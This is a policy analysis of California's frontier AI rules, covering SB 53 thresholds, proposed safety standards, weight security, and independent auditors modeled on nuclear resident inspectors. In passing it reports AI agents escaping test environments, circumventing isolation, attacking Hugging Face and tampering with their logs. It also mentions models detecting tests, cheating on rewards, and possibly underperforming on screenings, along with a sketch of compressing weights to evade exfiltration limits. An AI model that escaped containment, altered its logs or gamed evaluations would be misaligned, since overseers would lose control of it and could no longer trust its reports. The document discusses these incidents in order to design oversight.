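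The word "baseline" is ambiguous. Newsom's September executive order had already credited SB 53 with establishing "baseline requirements" for safe AI, but those mostly require companies to make plans, publish them and report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had also called for policymakers to set clear standards to guide what companies disclose. Such a standard might define how to measure a model's hacking ability, so that readers could compare two companies' results, but let each company decide how much ability is too much. A more demanding standard would also set that limit. Moses notes that no California law currently sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

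Several bodies could write the standards. The Government Operations Agency will already be setting criteria for verification organizations. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create a California AI Safety Commission, an independent body with authority to regulate frontier AI companies. An independent commission could build up specialist staff and would be less affected by a change of governor, but an existing agency could start sooner.

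Updating the standards is at least as important as writing them. If legislators put the details in a statute, as they did with SB 53's definitions, every revision needs a new bill. They could instead let an agency write the details as regulations and revise them itself. The agency would normally have to allow at least 45 days for public comment and then send the text to another state office for legal review. This process is slow compared with AI development but much faster than waiting for the next legislative session.

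Bills that legislators introduced on 7 December would also create safety standards, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), though these may differ from the standards the agency intended.

### Protecting model weights under three kinds of rule

Theft of model weights is a useful test because there is little dispute about the goal of preventing it, though how much protection is enough remains an open question. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, found that nearly all of them require security measures such as protecting weights from unauthorized access.

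Under SB 53, the developer decides which attackers to defend against. A company could write in its framework that it will protect its model weights from ordinary criminals but not from foreign intelligence services, and then do exactly that. If a foreign intelligence service then copied the weights, the company would probably still have complied with the law.

A prescriptive rule would specify which safeguards the company must use. The state might require two employees to approve any copying of the weights, for example, and limit how much data can leave the computers that hold them. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. If no more than 10 gigabytes could leave each day, a thief would need 200 days to steal the whole model, which would give the company a fair chance of noticing.

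The same limit also shows how such rules become outdated. Engineers can often compress weights to about half a byte each without ruining the model. A thief who compressed them before sending them out would need only 50 days. If the regulation still allowed 10 gigabytes a day, the company would comply but have only a quarter of the protection its drafters intended. A company with a much better defense might also have to keep the old limit.

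An outcome-based rule would specify the result and let companies choose the method. For instance, the state could require companies to protect model weights from theft by a well-funded criminal group with help from one employee. To set the required level of protection, it could use an existing scale from the research organization RAND, which in 2024 described five levels of security for model weights, ranging from defenses against amateur hackers to those against the most capable nation-states.

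Proving that a company meets an outcome-based rule is hard. A year without a known theft could mean that security was good, that nobody tried or that nobody noticed. The state would need skilled testers to attack the company in a controlled exercise, and a failed attack would show only that this team could not get in with the time and tools it had.

| What happens | Company-written framework | Prescriptive rule | Outcome-based rule |
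|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals steal the weights from a company that followed its own plan | No violation | Violation only if the company skipped a required safeguard | Violation, if the rule covers this kind of attacker |
| A company replaces a required safeguard with a better one | Allowed, though the framework may need an update | Violation until the state changes the rule | Allowed |
| Security is poor, but nobody has attacked | Violation only if the framework promised better | Violation if a required safeguard is missing | Hard to establish without a test attack |

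A combination would probably work best for protecting model weights. Inspectors could check a short list of basic safeguards at any time, and an outcome-based test could cover the more sophisticated attacks that no list will anticipate.

### New York and the European Union

New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have barred companies from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten law, due to take effect in January 2027, relies on company-written frameworks instead of that outcome-based rule.

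RAISE is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. It gives companies 72 hours to report incidents, and its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. However, CSIS notes that RAISE has no whistleblower protections. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Mandatory standards for the models themselves would be a departure from this approach, which California started.

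The EU has gone further than any of the three states. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* names the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models as the closest existing counterpart to SB 53. The EU act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show that they have done so by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the act in other ways.

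Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, as companies do in California, but must justify them to a regulator. For security, the code lists specific safeguards but allows alternatives that achieve the same goals, similar to the combination described above for model weights.

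EU penalties are also much larger. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. It is too early to tell whether the threat of such fines makes companies safer.

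### Is the state ready to write standards?

The best argument for state-set standards is that AI companies assess the safety of their own work while competing with one another. A company that delays a release to improve security bears the whole cost, although much of the benefit goes to the public. If every company has to meet the same minimum, a careful company no longer falls behind its competitors by meeting it.

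Some of the industry now accepts part of this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the company's own incidents show why the whole industry needs stronger safety and cybersecurity standards, and it asks governments to enact requirements. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its failures as an industry-wide problem, and large companies can often afford compliance costs that smaller rivals can't. Still, OpenAI's position makes it harder to argue that all mandatory standards would be unworkable.

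Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues for leaving SB 53 roughly as it is, because a transparency law leaves developers room to experiment while giving the state the data it needs to deal with risks as they emerge. This was a good reason to begin with disclosure in 2025, but it is less persuasive after a summer in which the state's reporting rules missed the most important incidents.

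The lack of settled science is a more serious objection. To set a limit on how much help a model may give someone building a biological weapon, the state would need a reliable way to measure that help. Test results can vary with the participants' skill, the time they have and how well they know the model. Officials would then have to decide how much added risk the public should accept, which is a political judgment as much as a scientific one. Lawmakers elsewhere face the same difficulty. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts defining harms and acceptable risks first in its list of gaps to fill.

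This objection applies far more to some standards than to others. A state can require companies to check that a test environment is cut off from the internet before running a hacking test in it, even without a theory of machine intelligence. Anthropic's agents got out through a configuration error, which such a check could catch. OpenAI's case is harder because its agents circumvented controls that were supposed to isolate them. A standard for that case would also have to cover how well the controls withstand an attack from inside and how quickly someone notices when they fail.

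California could therefore begin by setting standards for security, containment during tests and record preservation, where engineers already know a good deal about what works. Companies could keep setting their own limits on dangerous capabilities for now, while the state standardizes how they measure and report those capabilities. This would be less than the release's language suggests, but much more than SB 53 requires.

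Money can partly solve the practical problem of finding experts. The state has to compete for specialists with companies that pay far more, but it doesn't need to employ everyone who helps. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code, which took about ten months and drew comments from more than a thousand participants. California could start from that text, but it would still need permanent staff who could judge whether a company's proposed alternative was as good as the listed safeguard.

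Tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), and it could weaken state standards too. A poor minimum standard could itself do some harm, because a company could cite it as official approval of practices that a court or the public might otherwise question. Legislators could limit that risk by keeping SB 53's requirement that companies follow their own frameworks, so that a company that promised more than the minimum would still have to deliver it. They could also make each technical standard expire, perhaps after two years, unless the agency reviewed and renewed it.

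## Which companies would be covered and what they would have to do

The governor's office has given several descriptions of which companies the new standards would cover. In its November release, it promises standards for "all AI developers" in one place and "all AI companies" in another, but describes independent oversight as applying to "powerful AI models." The governor's September order was mainly about frontier developers.

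The release does not define an AI developer or set a threshold for size, computing power or revenue. Read literally, "all AI developers" includes a two-person company that trains a spam filter, which would need independent testing at every stage. That is almost certainly not the intended meaning. The phrase might mean every developer of a frontier model, regardless of revenue. Or the state might apply some basic standards widely and limit testing and shutdown powers to the most capable models.

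Press accounts suggest that officials mainly had the big labs in mind. Johnson reported that the shutdown power would apply when companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as ‘Template’ for Washington* (2026), describes independent monitors working inside labs. Neither account specifies what the state would require of small developers, so legislators would have to decide. They could cover very few companies. According to Focal News, one of the December bills would cap RSI only at the five fastest-moving labs.

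### SB 53's two thresholds

The definitions in California's current law, *SB 53* (2025), are a starting point. The law applies to foundation models, which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A foundation model is also a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

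The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training for a particular purpose, usually on much less data. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt tasks and rewards it for success. The definition does not mention the computing power used to run a finished model for customers or to produce training data with another model.

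A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has started to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power. A company planning a large enough training run therefore becomes a frontier developer when the run begins. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls or that share its owner. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million and also covered foundation models below the computing threshold.

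The revenue test has some odd results. A lab with $20 million in sales is a large frontier developer if a $50 billion retailer owns it, but an independent start-up with $3 billion from investors and no sales is not. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not face the heavier duties until January 2028, even if its models had been among the most capable in the world for a year.

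Developers below the revenue line must still publish basic information about a model, even before they have any revenue, according to Lawfare. They must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Few companies reach even the first threshold, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says SB 53 directly affects "only a handful" of them.

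### Estimating a model's training compute

A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

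6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about one-sixteenth of the threshold. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens exceeds it:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate then counts only the active ones. If the second model activated 50 billion parameters at a time, its total would fall to 6 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold, even though it still has a trillion parameters. Later training can raise a model's total above the threshold. A model with 300 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data would start at 7.2 × 10^25 operations, and another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would make it a frontier model.

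A California Legislature bill analysis quotes a supporter of SB 53 as saying that companies at this scale spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A rough calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, not counting salaries, data and failed experiments.

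### Four hypothetical companies

A San Francisco lab with $10 billion in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations would clearly count as a large frontier developer. The recommendations would also require outside testing during training and give the state the power to stop the model.

The next company, a San Diego start-up with $5 million in revenue, downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The start-up uses another 10^23 operations to train the model to find software vulnerabilities, then sells access to it. The modified model is a frontier model because its compute total includes the original training. But the start-up is probably not a frontier developer, since SB 53 defines one by the computing power "the person has used," and the start-up used a thousandth of the threshold. A lawyer could argue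 that the original training counts toward the start-up's total too, because the definition of a developer refers back to the rule for counting a model's compute. Under that reading, anyone who modified such a model on a few rented chips would be a frontier developer.

The natural reading also leaves a gap when two companies train the same model in turn. If one uses 8 × 10^25 operations and the other adds 3 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the finished model a frontier model, but neither company has used enough computing power to be a frontier developer.

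The third company is based abroad and has no California office. Its corporate group has $2 billion in revenue, and it publishes the weights of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 sets no condition on where a developer is based, and it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify. Under the law's text, this company has the same duties as the San Francisco lab.

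Enforcing them would be much harder. A California court can generally hear a case like this only if the company directed some activity at the state. Selling subscriptions to Californians would probably be enough, but posting free model weights for the whole world might not be. The attorney general might then have to collect any penalty abroad. Newsom's order counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies as Californian, so the same problem could arise with some of the other 18. The proposed ballot measure for a state AI commission would probably not cover this company, because the Legislative Analyst's Office describes the measure as applying to companies that do substantial AI research and development in California.

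The fourth company is a Fresno insurer that uses the San Francisco lab's model, through an API, to answer customers' questions. It does not train models or hold the weights. SB 53 imposes no duties on it, and the recommendations probably would not either, unless "AI companies" includes companies that only use AI.

The table compares SB 53 with the recommendations as the governor's office summarized them. Moses points out that current law doesn't require any of the four to hire an auditor. "If covered" means the duty depends on how legislators define an AI developer.

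| Stage | Leading lab | Fine-tuning start-up | Foreign developer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, now | Follow its own safety framework | Probably nothing | Same as the lab, on paper | Nothing |
| Training, recommended | Meet state standards, accept independent testing and respect any RSI cap | Standards and testing, if covered | Same as the lab, on paper | Probably nothing |
| Internal use, now | Send the state summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments | Probably nothing | Same as the lab, on paper | Nothing |
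| Internal use, recommended | Testing during "development," which may include internal use | Same, if covered | Same as the lab, on paper | Probably nothing |
| Release, now | Publish a transparency report with risk assessments | Probably nothing | Same as the lab, on paper | Nothing |
| Release, recommended | Testing and a verified shutdown procedure | Same, if covered | Same, though published weights have no off switch | Probably nothing |
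| After release, now | Report critical safety incidents | Probably nothing | Same as the lab, on paper | Nothing, though it may file a public report |
| After release, recommended | Report more incidents and obey emergency shutdown orders | Same, if covered, for copies it controls | Same, but an order cannot recall downloaded copies | Lose the service if the state stops the lab's model |

The wording matters most to the start-up, which could go from having almost no duties to needing an outside tester before it can sell its first product. The foreign developer might notice little change, although its model could be just as dangerous and nobody could withdraw it. The UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases as a gap in regulation, and such safeguards have to work before a model is published. California could try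 to regulate companies in the state that host copies of a foreign model, but the governor's press release does not mention hosts.

The rules may still affect companies they don't cover. If the insurer depends on one model to handle claims, an emergency order to the lab could stop the insurer's work too. Such businesses would be sensible to keep a second supplier or a manual procedure, whether or not the law requires it.

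### Does computing power still track danger?

Training compute is a reasonable first guide to what a general-purpose model can do. Developers have usually made models more capable by using more compute to train them, and they know roughly how much they will use before they start. Nearly every small company also avoids having to work out whether it is covered, because few can afford a training run large enough to reach the threshold.

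But the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve it about every eight months. If that rate held for two years, a developer could match a model that once needed 10^26 operations with about 1.25 × 10^25. The new model would be just as capable but well below SB 53's threshold. Cheaper chips widen the law's reach, because more companies can afford to train models above a fixed threshold, including some models that are no longer remarkable.

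A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, a method called distillation. The small model picks up some of the larger one's ability, but SB 53's definition doesn't clearly count the larger model's compute toward the small model's total. A specialized model, such as one that only designs proteins, might help someone make a dangerous toxin, but it is not a foundation model, so even a much lower threshold would miss it. Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047 in 2024.

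Rules based on training compute also don't account for how many copies of a model a company runs. Much of the danger in the Hugging Face attack came from hundreds of agents working together, and a company that runs a thousand copies of a model may create a far greater risk than one that runs a single copy. A rule based on how a company uses its models would account for this difference, but it would be harder to apply because use can change within hours.

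### What compliance would cost, and for whom

The November release does not estimate what compliance would cost companies. The Legislative Analyst's Office prepared a fiscal estimate for the proposed AI commission, but it covers public budgets. SB 53 itself probably adds fairly little to what large developers were already spending. The California Legislature noted in its findings that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law lets a company put the required disclosures in the model documentation it publishes anyway.

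Independent testing would cost more. If the San Francisco lab hired ten people at $400,000 each, including overheads, and paid outside testers $1 million for each of three models a year, it would spend $7 million, or 0.07 percent of its revenue. If testing delayed a model worth $1 billion a year in sales by two weeks, the lab would lose about $38 million, so it would have more reason to object to delays than to the testers' fees.

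For the San Diego start-up, even a tenth of that $7 million would be 14 percent of its revenue. Legislators had this problem in mind when they wrote SB 53, citing "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" in its findings. Their solution works well for a start-up that makes a writing assistant but badly for one that sells a hacking tool, because the company's small revenue doesn't limit the damage its customers can do.

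Screening tests would handle both better than a single cutoff. The state could supply a short, standard set of tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and helping with biological weapons, and ask developers of general-purpose models well below 10^26 operations to run them. Companies whose models scored low would file the results and have little else to do. Models that scored high would have to undergo independent testing, whatever the company's size. Developers might deliberately make a model do badly, so the state would need to repeat some of the tests itself.

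If a start-up modifies someone else's model and an independent tester has already examined the original, the start-up should have to test only its changes, including whether its training removed any safeguards. This would be cheap for most start-ups. Those building on an untested foreign model would have to pay for the whole examination, which would encourage them to choose models from companies that submit to testing. Foreign developers would then have a commercial reason to cooperate with California, which the state otherwise has trouble giving them.

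The Department of Technology's first yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the answer. A compute threshold is simple and a company can apply it before training, but outsiders can't easily check it because they rarely know how long a company trained a model or on how many chips. Outsiders can repeat capability tests, but only once there is a model to test. The department must also consider thresholds elsewhere. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

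## Independent testing and auditors inside AI companies

Someone outside the companies the state covers will have to check that they meet its standards. California legislators have tried several times to require this. SB 1047 would have made developers hire auditors every year from 2026. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators cut the requirement. A California Legislature bill analysis explained the later start as time for the auditing industry to grow. As of July 2026, California had no law requiring AI audits, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

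The two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 did not change this. They regulate auditors but do not require companies to undergo audits, despite the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

### SB 813 and verification organizations

An independent verification organization is an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as an expert in assessing the risks of AI models and choosing how to measure them. It can be a company, a nonprofit or an academic institution. Under SB 813, as posted on GovBuddy, an applicant sends the agency evidence of its qualifications, along with the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency has yet to write the criteria for judging applications, but they must at least cover the applicant's ability to assess risk, its technical staff, its handling of conflicts of interest and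 its independence from the companies it assesses.

To count as independent, the organization cannot depend on the company it assesses for its operations or management, and must reach its conclusions free of the company's control. The company may pay it market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Under this rule, a tester could charge $1 million whether the model passes or fails, but not $500,000 plus a $500,000 bonus for a favorable report.

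The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and consider grounds such as misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses. It must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, but their employers would all benefit from easy tests.

Companies don't have to hire a verification organization, but SB 813 gives them a modest incentive to do so. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard counts as relevant evidence. It isn't conclusive, so a jury could still find that the company had been careless.

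The required criteria refer to AI systems and models "in operation," which may not cover a model in training. The agency could therefore designate organizations that are good at testing finished products but have never examined a training run. Because the law sets only the minimum the agency must consider, it would be sensible to ask from the start for skill in both testing finished products and examining training runs.

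### AB 1405 and the auditor registry

AB 1405 covers a wider group. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, without registering with the agency. Checking whether a lab follows its frontier AI framework would count. Measuring how well a model can hack probably would not, because California sets no limit on that ability. If the state set one, the test could count.

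Registration proves little about an auditor's competence. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), to register, an auditor pays a fee, lists its certifications and the laws it audits under, describes its services in up to 500 words and files its operating procedures. The agency publishes this information with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor.

The rules on conduct are stricter. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, or assign anyone to the audit who had a significant role in the audited area at the company during the previous 12 months. Individuals may not seek a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule, so auditors can now seek one as soon as the audit ends.

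Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond.

### Could mandatory testing start sooner?

Newsom's executive order brought forward two of the dates in these laws.

| Step | Deadline in the statute | Deadline in the executive order |
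|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria and procedures for verification organizations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the auditor registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban unregistered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

The governor can speed up his own agency's work, but he cannot change the start date the Legislature set for the ban. For 13 months, auditors will therefore be able to register without being required to. Neither the laws nor the order sets a deadline for designating the first verification organization.

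Legislators could still require testing before any of these dates. AB 1405 does not delay audits that other laws require sooner, and until 2029 it does not stop unregistered auditors from working. An ordinary bill signed in the fall of 2027 would take effect in January 2028, eight months after the criteria are due. An urgency bill, which needs two-thirds of each house, could take effect as soon as the governor signed it, possibly before California had designated anyone to do the testing.

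An early law could let the agency approve temporary evaluators. It could also require companies to give evaluators access first, and require models to pass standards later, once the state has written them. This would give evaluators some months of practice before their findings could delay a release.

### What an auditor inside a lab would need to see

Under the agency's recommendation, companies could no longer choose whether to hire a tester, and testing would begin before a product existed. The Governor of California describes the oversight as mandatory and "ongoing." His release does not specify how often testing would happen, whether SB 813's organizations would do it, who would choose the testers or who would see the results.

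The release also does not settle whether the testers would work onsite, as Politico's account suggests they would. The ASSURE Act, introduced in December, would put auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

Outsiders can find some faults without access to the company. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo-cropping tool favored white faces over Black ones, and Twitter later confirmed it. But OpenAI's customers could not have noticed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the company was running them in an internal test.

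To follow a training run, an auditor would need to know how much computing power the company was using, what behavior it was rewarding and which intermediate versions of the model it had saved. Testing those versions could reveal a dangerous ability months before release. The rewards matter because a model rewarded for high test scores may learn to cheat. The auditor can run its tests on the company's computers without needing a copy of the weights.

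To check internal use of a model, the auditor would start with a list of every place where staff or other systems run it, and what each copy can reach, such as the internet or the company's code. The auditor would then compare the list with network records to find anything missing from it. An auditor could have found the configuration error behind Anthropic's breakouts within minutes by trying to open an outside website from inside the company's test environment.

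The company's safety test results should include tests that went badly or that staff abandoned. If the company ran an evaluation ten times and reported only the best result, the auditor should see all ten results. The auditor should also repeat some of the tests with methods the company doesn't know in advance. Models sometimes recognize a test and behave better during it, so even an honest company can produce misleading results.

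Logs of what agents did are the hardest material for auditors to handle. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their logs, so an auditor would want a second set of records that the agents could not alter, perhaps from network equipment. Auditors will also have to use AI to read most of the logs, because one person spending a minute on each of the 70,000 messages on the agents' message board would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks. The best available model may belong to the company being audited.

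### When the auditor finds a fault

AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the company a report on the results, any deficiencies and, where appropriate, how to fix them. The report must also disclose any gaps in the auditor's access. The law does not require anyone to send the report to the state. Under SB 813, verification organizations report to the agency and the Legislature every year, but only on their own methods, governance and funding. An auditor that found a serious breach could therefore fulfill its legal duties by telling the company in writing, without informing the state.

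Other proposals would give the findings to more people. The early version of SB 53 would have sent audit results to the attorney general. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year, lets the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency see the reports, and makes companies publish summaries. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a framework under which an independent evaluator would publish a review of a developer's latest risk report, including any disagreement with its main claims.

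The more dangerous a fault is, the sooner the auditor should report it to the state. Suppose an auditor finds that a test environment can reach the internet. If the company closes the connection that afternoon, the auditor can retest it and record the fault in its next report. If the company refuses, the auditor should tell the state agency within a day or so. If AI agents are already attacking someone else's computers, the auditor should call the Office of Emergency Services at the same time as it tells the company.

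The auditor probably shouldn't have the power to stop a training run. A mistaken halt could cost the company millions of dollars and bring a lawsuit, and fear of that might make a private auditor timid. The auditor could instead recommend a halt and leave the order to state officials. It would also need legal protection for reporting a client in good faith, which differs from AB 1405's protection for an auditor's employees who report that the auditor is breaking the law.

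### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The United States already stations resident inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began the program in the late 1970s and expanded it after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Each operating site normally has at least two inspectors, who walk through the plant, watch equipment tests, read maintenance records and question the staff. Federal rules require the operator to give them office space and immediate, unfettered access, and bar employees from warning one another that an inspector is coming.

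A resident inspector who finds a problem raises it with the operator and reports it to the NRC, which grades its safety significance on a four-color scale from green to red. More serious findings lead to more inspections, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down. The inspectors are federal employees, and the NRC normally moves them after seven years at most so they don't become too close to the people they inspect. The industry pays most of the cost through fees, but operators do not choose their inspectors.

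Even so, the system failed badly at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimeter of inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had been spreading for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, later concluded that the NRC should have caught it.

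The NRC's senior staff had suspected cracking in reactors of this type and considered ordering Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but they let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that the staff had done this largely to spare the owner expense.

The inspectors had access because they were onsite, but they still had to look in the right place, and their superiors still had to accept the cost of acting. California could reduce the risk that resident auditors miss something by sending visiting specialists to repeat some of their work. Getting superiors to accept the cost is harder, because a week's delay at a leading AI lab could cost far more than a week's lost electricity.

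AI auditors would also lack two advantages that nuclear inspectors have. The NRC inspects against detailed technical requirements that engineers have refined for decades, while California has not written its AI standards. And a resident inspector works for the regulator, but a verification organization would be private and might need the company's business next year. Permanent access is still more useful in a lab than in a power plant, provided someone checks the right records, because a lab can give a model new permissions in an afternoon, whereas a reactor's design changes slowly.

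### Who could do the work today

Only a few organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute, have tested frontier models for loss of control or advanced hacking. Accounting firms have far more staff and could check whether a company followed its own procedures, but most would need new specialists to judge whether a model was dangerous.

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed AB 1405 in 2025, calling the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent." They said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and resources for complex audits. These groups had a reason to make auditing look impractical, but people in the field share some of their concern.

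Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators, including a former OpenAI whistleblower, signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators. Johnson says California now has to deal with conflicts of interest and the difficulty of auditing a general-purpose technology. An inspector can check all the ways an elevator can fail because there are fairly few of them. A tester who spends a month with a frontier model can show that it will do certain dangerous things, but can't rule out others.

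Access has been as limited as staff. Two full-time auditors would spend at least as much time onsite in their first two weeks as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent at OpenAI, and the auditors could choose which period to examine.

A rough calculation suggests that money would not be the main obstacle. If six companies each had eight embedded specialists, and each specialist cost $400,000 a year including overheads, the total would be $19.2 million a year. Each company's share would be $3.2 million, or about 0.03 percent of revenue for a lab with annual revenue of $10 billion.

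Finding 48 qualified people would be much harder. Many of the best candidates work for the labs, and AB 1405's 12-month rule would keep some of them from auditing their former employers right away. The labs also need auditors themselves, because a White House deadline requires six of them to hire some by the end of 2026. California may have to start with only the largest labs, or with smaller teams that concentrate on containment and internal use.

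### Who pays and who chooses

SB 813 removes the most blatant conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the audit's result. But auditors know that companies free to choose can still hire someone more lenient the next year. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' mortgage securities and could switch to another agency.

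An evaluator that charges nothing can still depend on the company it investigates. METR was not paid for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, but *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry ran on credits that OpenAI paid for. AI companies charge by the token, and the bill came to $400,000. This doesn't show that METR softened its findings, but it does show that an outside group may be unable to examine a large incident unless the developer covers the computing costs. OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 cases. Investigating all of them at the same price would cost over $32 million, though most of the inquiries would presumably be much smaller.

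In its proposed framework, Anthropic suggests paying evaluators with government money or from a shared fund, so that they do not rely on any one developer. California could charge every covered lab a fee and assign the auditors itself, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. Companies would pay about the same as if they hired the auditors themselves, but they could not shop for a lenient one. The state would be responsible for a bad assignment, which might give officials a reason to take complaints about auditors seriously.

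Auditors can also lose independence for reasons other than money. Those who share an office with the engineers for years, and rely on them to explain the systems, may come to see risks as the engineers do. Moving auditors between companies every two or three years would help, though some knowledge would be lost with each move. Legislators should also restore the 12-month wait before an auditor can take a job with the company, at least for those who lead audits. Applying it to every junior tester might discourage too many people from entering a field that is already short of staff.

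### Trade secrets and theft

An auditor with full access to a lab could learn how it trains its models, which competitors would pay a great deal to know. The same access would attract foreign intelligence services. This is a good argument for having auditors work onsite, using the company's machines behind its security, so that they do not have to take anything sensitive out of the building.

Anthropic's framework would give evaluators access to the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, but forbid them to copy, keep or disclose confidential information. They could generally publish anything else, including complaints about how the company had treated them. A broad confidentiality agreement could instead let the company keep a critical report secret.

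This proposal does not fit easily with AB 1405, which requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years. An auditor that worked for several labs would build up an archive of their weaknesses that might be easier to break into than any of the labs. The final law also omits an earlier version's ban on disclosing confidential information, although the agency can adopt further professional standards.

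The company could keep the most sensitive records in a sealed archive that the state has a right to access. The auditor would keep only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the files. If the company later altered a file, the code would no longer match. Legislators would probably have to amend AB 1405 to allow this.

### Support and opposition

OpenAI supported both laws and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Supporting the state laws committed it to little, since they do not require companies to hire an auditor. Its call for mandatory national rules is a larger commitment, though a single national standard would also suit a company that operates in every state.

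The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the laws. It argued that California would create its own auditing and standards regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could add to a patchwork of conflicting rules. SB 813 partly meets this objection by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing auditing standards and accept audits that companies have done for similar rules elsewhere, both as far as practicable. A company could still face different requirements in California and Illinois if officials in the two states read "practicable" differently.

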